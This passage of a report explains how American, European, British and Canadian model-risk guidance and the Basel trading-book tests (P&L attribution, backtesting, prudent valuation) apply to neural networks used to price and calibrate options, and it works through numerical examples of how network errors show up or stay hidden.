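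The claim by Horvath and colleagues was too optimistic under the rules of 2019. They were right that the bank could keep its validation of the stochastic model's theory, but the network added an approximation that the bank had to document, test at its limits and monitor. This extra work was moderate, and similar to that for any other fast approximation. Under SR 26-2 the claim is closer to the truth for regulators, because they no longer prescribe these tests and will not criticise a bank merely for leaving them out. Risk managers still have much the same work, because the network is no safer than before.

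### Arguments over the lighter approach

A columnist in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models, and SR 26-2 as a recognition that not using models is also a risk. If heavy validation requirements keep a bank from using neural networks to price options, it may stay with a less realistic model because that model is quick. Horvath and colleagues observe that ease of computation has often mattered more than accuracy in banks' choice of models, and credit SABR's popularity to its almost instant formula and Heston's largely to convenient Fourier pricing.

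Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for a lighter touch on low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). A week later, she said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). She has also called for less oversight of smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*). A network that prices a large exotic book is not a low-risk use, so the first argument hardly applies to it. Harker (2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*) argues that the recent guidance stopped short of rules for AI, but that examiners already have tools to check that such systems operate safely.

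Critics have focused on what the agencies excluded from the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must resolve many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. These objections have little bearing on pricing networks, which the guidance covers.

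The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned about oversight of risks that AI makes worse, not SR 26-2 specifically, but the same reasoning applies to a pricing network. Its rare, large errors can stay hidden for years in calm markets, and the 2026 guidance gives examiners less power to insist on the tests that would find them before they cause a loss.

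The lighter approach is easier to defend for a forward network, because a bank that keeps its slow model can measure the network's error at any time. It is hardest to defend for market-trained networks, which have no exact reference price and are most likely to fail in the ways covered by the omitted warnings about held-out data and extreme inputs.

### The planned request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also announced plans for a request for information, a formal invitation for public comment. The OCC said in April that the request would appear "in the near future" and cover model risk management in general, with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including generative AI, agentic AI and "AI-based models". The last category is broad enough to include pricing networks. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December 2026.

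Meanwhile, the OCC acted alone in issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

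The framework changes little for pricing networks. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) confirms that the April guidance, SR 26-2, still applies to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems. If an AI agent in a trading system gets a price from a forward network, quotes it to a client and places the hedge, the framework is the better fit for the agent, while the network remains under SR 26-2. The OCC suggests in the framework that controls could be stricter where an agent's failure would have worse consequences. By that standard, a small pricing network deserves closer checks once an agent can trade on its output without a person looking at the price.

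## Rules in Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada, and the Basel trading-book tests

Supervisors look more closely at a pricing network once a capital calculation depends on it. Banks have to hold capital against trading losses and against the default of their counterparties. A bank needs a supervisor's permission to calculate the amount with its own model instead of the regulators' standard formula. Every such model contains pricing functions, because the bank has to revalue its trades under many possible market moves.

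### The European guide and its legal force

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large euro-area banks. Its *Guide to internal models* (ECB, 2026) explains how it applies EU law to these models. The current version, dated 26 June 2026, differs from the previous one only in that it omits some credit-risk material. The larger changes came in July 2025, when the ECB (2025) announced that it had clarified its expectations on machine learning.

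The guide does not bind banks, and the ECB (2026) said in a press release on the day the latest version came out that its supervisory publications create no new legal obligations. But the guide interprets the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), which does bind them. The ECB can therefore cite an article of law, unlike an American examiner applying SR 26-2, and it warns that it may treat a persistent pricing error as a breach if the error makes exposures look too small and the bank does not correct it.

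A network that only helps traders quote prices falls outside the guide's formal scope. It still matters indirectly, because the ECB uses front-office prices as the benchmark for the prices in a bank's risk systems.

### A network as an approximated pricing function

The American guidance leaves open whether a forward network is a separate model or a new implementation of an old one. The definitions in the counterparty chapter of the ECB guide come close to settling this. A pricing model is the mathematical model, such as rough Bergomi. A pricing function is a particular implementation of that model, including the input data, the calibration method and the numerical method (the ECB's example is Monte Carlo simulation). A bank that replaces the simulator with a network therefore has a new pricing function for the same pricing model, and has to validate the network as a new pricing function.

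The most detailed expectations concern counterparty risk. To estimate how much a counterparty might owe when it defaults, a bank simulates many future market scenarios and reprices every trade in each of them, a task well suited to a fast network. The ECB considers it best practice to use pricing functions that are not approximations of those in a benchmarking system, usually the front office's. Where that is not feasible, a bank may use approximations if it validates them.

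Validation starts with today's prices. The ECB recommends at least three limits on the difference between each trade's value in the risk system and its benchmark value:

- an absolute amount
- a percentage of the contract's notional amount (the principal on which its payments depend)
- a percentage of the benchmark value itself

One limit is not enough, as the earlier example of a one-month swaption shows. The swaption is worth 35,000 on a principal of 100 million. An error of 26,500, about the average for the network of Büchel and colleagues, is less than 0.03% of the principal but 76% of the swaption's value, so only the last limit would be likely to be exceeded.

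Matching today's prices is weak evidence that a network will be accurate in simulated future scenarios. A network trained on volatilities between 10% and 40% may price every trade correctly today and still fail in a scenario two years ahead in which volatility reaches 60%. The ECB therefore considers it best practice to check that changes in value along the simulated paths are reliable compared with those from the unapproximated function. For a forward network, this is the most useful test in the guide because it covers the conditions in which the risk system will use the network. It also needs the most computation, because the bank has to run the slow model on a sample of simulated scenarios.

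If a difference persists, the bank can move the affected trades to a regulatory standard method. In the ECB's view, a bank should wait no more than ten business days in a quarter before doing so. The bank can instead keep the trades in its model and correct them by setting today's value to the benchmark and adjusting future values without lowering the estimated exposure. Either way, it should look for the cause of the difference.

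A weakness in the model or its validation can also raise the capital requirement for every counterparty. The exposure value is the model's estimate multiplied by a factor called alpha, normally 1.4, which the ECB can raise in steps of 0.05. One step raises all exposure values by about 3.6%, including those of trades the network never priced.

These checks depend on an independent benchmark. If the front office and the risk system use the same network, their prices agree however large the network's error is. The CRR requires an "appropriate independent benchmark", so such a bank should keep the slow model running on a sample of trades.

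### One-step and two-step calibration under the European guide

Büchel and colleagues drew on an earlier version of the guide to argue that banks should prefer forward networks to inverse ones. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The ECB's definition of a pricing function includes the method for calibrating it.
2. The ECB expects a bank to validate all the pricing functions in its internal model and to find pricing errors on individual trades.
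3. A network used in calibration therefore has to meet the same standard as one used in valuation.
4. An inverse network approximates the model's pricing function only implicitly. It offers no price to compare with the model's, and its weights are hard to interpret.
5. A forward network returns a price for each trade, which the bank can compare with the model's price and the market's, with a limit for each comparison.

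The first three steps still fit the 2026 text. The fourth is overstated, because a bank can put the inverse network's parameters into the stochastic model and obtain a price for every trade. But the bank cannot easily find the cause of an error. Suppose the market price is 10.00 and the repriced value is 9.80. The gap could arise because the stochastic model cannot fit the market or because the parameters are poor. If a conventional calibration gives 9.90, the network's parameters account for half the gap, but the bank has to run the slow calibration to learn this.

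A forward network does not need this extra calibration, because the bank can compare prices at the same parameters. Validating the inverse design is therefore harder, but still possible. The extra work is smallest where a conventional calibration is fast, but the network also saves the least time there.

The authors had a practical interest in the question because Büchel worked at Commerzbank, a bank that the ECB supervises. They considered their framework generally compliant but expected that supervisors might still object to fully replacing the conventional calibration. As a fallback, they proposed using the network only to supply starting values for the existing optimiser.

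### Machine learning and explainability

The ECB loosely defines machine learning as complex statistical techniques that have limited explainability and involve many fitted parameters, highly non-linear functions or a need for large amounts of data. The definition excludes linear regression and covers all three network designs, though a network with 53 weights is a borderline case. The ECB wrote its machine-learning expectations mainly for credit risk, but considers the part on mathematical methods relevant to market and counterparty risk too.

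A bank has to justify the complexity it adds. The ECB accepts efficiency as well as accuracy as a benefit, which is important for a forward network because its only advantage over the model it copies is speed. The level of scrutiny depends partly on whether the technique is a supporting or a central component. A forward network is usually a supporting component, whereas in a market-trained design the network is the whole pricing model.

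The ECB also expects validators to examine how much the results depend on the randomness of training, which means training the network from several random starts. They should pay particular attention to out-of-sample and out-of-time data. For a forward network, the nearest equivalent to out-of-time data is the euro swaption study's check on later months. The bank should be able to reproduce the training run, so it has to store the random seeds and sometimes the exact order of the examples.

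The ECB expects a bank to use explainability tools when the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is not straightforward. These tools should measure how much each input contributes across all predictions, and how much the main inputs contribute to each single prediction. The explanations have to be robust and accurate, and the bank should review the tools at least once a year. LIME's unstable results would make the robustness requirement hard to meet.

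SR 26-2 presents comparison with another model as an alternative to interpretability, but the ECB does not. A bank with a forward network has a good argument that the relationship between inputs and prices is already known, because the stochastic model defines it. It would still be prudent to give the validators some explanation.

Retraining can require permission too. The ECB generally expects a bank to classify its first switch from a traditional to a mostly machine-learning design as a material change. For market risk, the bank's policy must distinguish later model changes from routine maintenance. Adding last month's yield curves to the training data under an approved procedure looks like maintenance, while widening the network or changing the training range looks like a model change. A series of small updates can add up to a material change, and a bank may not split one material change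 into several minor ones. Market-trained networks that update themselves every night require the strictest monitoring, because the bank must prevent a material change from taking effect automatically.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in May 2023. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models for capital. Unlike the European guide, it covers all the models these banks use, including those that only price options for the trading desk.

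SS1/23 has five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. It has no separate test for an approximated pricing function, so a forward network falls under the general expectations on testing and documentation. Explainability matters mainly when models are classified, because it is one of the factors in judging complexity. A network that is hard to explain can therefore be put in a higher tier and be validated more often. The last principle suits pricing networks well because it includes restrictions on use, such as a rule that sends inputs outside the training range to the slow model.

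A supervisory statement sets out expectations rather than rules. But the PRA expects each bank to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, which makes its expectations harder to ignore.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and extends to insurers and other federally regulated institutions. Until then, the 2017 version applies to banks and other deposit-takers. The revised definition of a model explicitly includes machine-learning methods, so a bank cannot argue that a network is only numerical mathematics. Under E-23, institutions are expected to control each model in proportion to its risk, from design to retirement. The guideline sets no numerical limits for approximations. Explainability and the ability to update without human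 action are among the features that call for closer attention. Like SS1/23, E-23 is an expectation and not a statute, but the supervisor can act on a bank that manages its risks poorly.

### The profit-and-loss attribution test

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, requires a more mechanical check for trading desks whose capital comes from an internal model. The bank carries it out for each desk in four steps:

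1. Each day, take the desk's positions from the previous evening and calculate how their value changed, using the front office's pricing functions and market data. This is the hypothetical profit or loss.
2. Calculate the change for the same positions with the pricing functions and risk factors in the risk model. This is the risk-theoretical profit or loss.
3. Collect both series for the latest 250 business days.
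4. Compare the series with two statistics.

The Spearman correlation measures whether the good and bad days fall in the same order. It ranks the days within each series and compares the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between day i's two ranks and n is the number of days. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic ignores the order and measures whether the two series have the same spread of gains and losses. It is the largest gap between the shares of days in each series with a result below any given amount. With 250 days, each day counts for 0.004.

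| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | The desk keeps its internal model |
| Amber | anything between green and red | | The desk keeps its internal model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | The desk moves to the standardised approach |

The surcharge is the difference between standardised and internal-model capital, when standardised capital is higher, multiplied by half the amber desks' share of standardised capital. For example, if the green and amber desks need 100 million under the standardised approach, 20 million of it for the amber desks, and 60 million under the internal model, the factor is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the surcharge is 0.1 × 40 million = 4 million.

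#### How a network's error appears

Suppose the front office prices a book of exotic options with a slow, accurate model, and the risk system uses a network that understates every change in their value by 10%. The desk hedges with futures, which both systems price correctly. These are five days of results, in thousands:

| Day | Options, front office | Options, network | Hedge | Hypothetical result | Risk-theoretical result |
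|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | +45 | −47 | +3 | −2 |
| 2 | −30 | −27 | +31 | +1 | +4 |
| 3 | +20 | +18 | −21 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −60 | −54 | +54 | −6 | 0 |
| 5 | +10 | +9 | −8 | +2 | +1 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 108/120 = 0.10, well inside the red zone. Without the hedge, the network's results would be exactly 90% of the front office's, so the days would rank in the same order and the correlation would be 1. A hedge removes most of the profit and loss but none of the network's error, so well-hedged exotic desks, which are the most likely to want a network, are also the most at risk of failing the test.

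An unhedged desk can pass even with a poor network. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a network that understates every move by 10% produces a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of only about 0.025. It would have to understate moves by nearly a third to leave the green zone.

The test does not detect errors that both systems share. If the front office adopts the same network, both columns of results become −2, +4, −3, 0 and +1. The correlation is 1 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0, although the desk's true results have not changed. The test also misses errors that stay constant over time, even when the systems differ, because both figures measure changes in value. A network that overprices an option by 5,000 every day still gets the daily profit right.

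A bank therefore has an incentive to use one network everywhere. This is partly good, because risk systems have often used cruder approximations than a good forward network, and replacing them removes real differences. But passing the test then gives no information about the network itself.

To separate causes more precisely, the ECB may ask a bank to recalculate the hypothetical result with the risk system's pricing functions and, as far as possible, the front office's market data, so that most of the remaining difference comes from the pricing functions. It also expects banks to keep an inventory that matches the risk system's pricing functions to the front office's and grades each match green, amber or red. An independent unit should review the inventory every year, and a red grade requires a plan for improvement.

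### Backtesting

Backtesting compares a bank's risk forecasts with its results. Each day the risk model produces a value-at-risk figure, which the next day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. Over 250 days, a correct model should have two or three of these exceptions. The bank counts exceptions once with the hypothetical result and once with the actual result, which includes trading during the day, and takes the higher count.

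Under the Basel standard, up to four exceptions across the whole trading book leave the capital multiplier at 1.5. Five raise it to 1.7, and ten or more raise it to 2. A desk can no longer use its internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

A network that understates moves makes the value-at-risk forecast too low. For the unhedged desk, an error of 10% lowers value-at-risk by 10%. If results are normally distributed, the expected number of exceptions then rises from 2.5 to about 4.5. An error of 30% raises it to about 13, which is past the desk limit, although the same network would probably stay in the green zone of the attribution test. Backtesting therefore complements the attribution test by finding errors in the size of risk, but in calm markets this may take most of a year.

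The ECB lets a bank withdraw a backtesting exception caused by a technical fault, such as wrong data or a missing booking. It does not accept a changed pricing function or a model weakness that the bank has since fixed as a reason for withdrawal. Exceptions caused by a poor neural network therefore still count after the bank repairs it, until they drop out of the 250-day window.

If one network produces both the forecast and the daily result, an error they share is hard to find. For example, if the network understates moves in option value by 10%, both figures are 10% too small and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The actual result reflects independent price verification, in which staff outside the trading desk check valuations against market data, so it can reveal the error if the options have market quotes. For exotic options without quotes, the error may show up only when the bank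 closes the position. The ECB raises the same problem in counterparty risk, where some banks use the risk system's pricing functions for both the forecast and the outcome. It expects those banks to validate the functions more thoroughly.

Banks must also test their models on hypothetical portfolios, which the ECB wants them to design to isolate particular features. A portfolio of short-dated options with strikes far from the money, hedged with futures, would test the region where forward networks make their largest errors. The ECB does not expect banks to test products that their traders are not allowed to trade.

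### The valuation adjustment for model risk

EU law also requires prudent valuation, under which a bank deducts an allowance for the uncertainty in its fair values from its highest-quality capital. Part of this allowance covers model risk. Under a 2016 Commission regulation, the bank considers the range of models and calibrations that market participants use for a product and, where possible, values the product with the plausible alternatives. It then picks a value such that it is 90% confident it could sell the position at that price or better. Under the simpler of two aggregation methods, half the difference between this value and the fair value counts towards the deduction.

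In the earlier two-date example, a barrier call was worth 7.5 under one model and 5 under another that fitted the same vanilla prices. If a bank holds 100,000 of these calls at 7.5 each and settles on a prudent value of 5.5 each, the difference is 2 per call. The deduction is half of that, or 1 per call, which comes to 100,000 in total.

An error shared by all the models also leaves this adjustment unchanged. If the bank prices all the alternatives with networks trained on one simulator that overprices by 0.3, the fair value becomes 7.8 and the prudent value 5.8. The difference is still 2, so the deduction is the same, although the calls are now overvalued by 30,000 in total. The adjustment covers disagreement between reasonable models, and the bank should correct a known approximation error in the valuation itself.

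Forward networks can improve the adjustment because they let a bank quickly calibrate several models and price a product under each. An inverse network that returns a single set of parameters leaves out the alternatives, but one that returns a distribution over parameters, like the 2026 rough Heston network of Brigo and colleagues, directly shows the part of the range that comes from calibration. With a market-trained network, the bank can compare versions trained from different random starts, but the spread between them measures the instability of the bank's own method, not the range of models that other market participants use.

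### Implementation dates

The EU has twice postponed the trading-book rules that contain the attribution test. The first delay moved them to 1 January 2026, the date still given in the foreword to the ECB guide. In July 2025, Finadium's *ECB updates internal models guide for revised Basel framework* reported a planned second delay to the start of 2027, which became law in September 2025. Until the new rules apply, euro-area banks calculate market-risk capital with their older value-at-risk models, which the guide covers in a separate chapter.

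| | Model-risk text | New internal-model rules for trading books |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area | ECB guide, current version of 26 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | SS1/23, in effect since 17 May 2024 | 1 January 2028, a year after most of the Basel package |
| Canada | Revised E-23, from 1 May 2027 | In effect since the 2024 financial year |

### The designs against the main requirements

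The table assumes that the front office prices with a conventional method and the risk system uses the network, except in the market-trained design, where both are likely to use it.

| Requirement | Conventional stochastic model | Forward network | Inverse network | Market-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for each trade | A second implementation or market prices | The stochastic model at the same parameters | The stochastic model after repricing, plus a conventional calibration to find the cause of a gap | Market prices, or a different model |
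| ECB machine-learning expectations | Do not apply | Apply, usually to a supporting component | Apply to the calibration method | Apply to the whole pricing model |
| Explainability | Parameters have meanings | Parameters keep their meanings, and the price comparison is the main evidence | Parameters have meanings, but their derivation is opaque | Depends on explainability tools |
| Out-of-time evidence | Market fit and hedging on later dates | The same, plus the network's error on later parameters and curves | The same, plus repricing errors on later surfaces | Pricing and hedging errors on later dates, which are the main test |
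| Attribution test | Differences come from simplifications in the risk system | Changes in the approximation error appear, most of all on hedged desks | Poor parameters appear if the front office calibrates conventionally | Little information if both systems use the network |
| Backtesting | Exposes understated risk | The same, unless the front office shares the network | The same, unless the front office shares the parameters | Weak for options without market quotes |
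| Valuation adjustment | Alternative models are available but slow | Alternative models are fast to run | A single set of parameters hides the range | Needs outside models to supply the range |
| Updating | Daily recalibration is routine | Daily recalibration is routine, and retraining needs checks | Retraining changes the calibration method | Retraining can change the pricing model itself |
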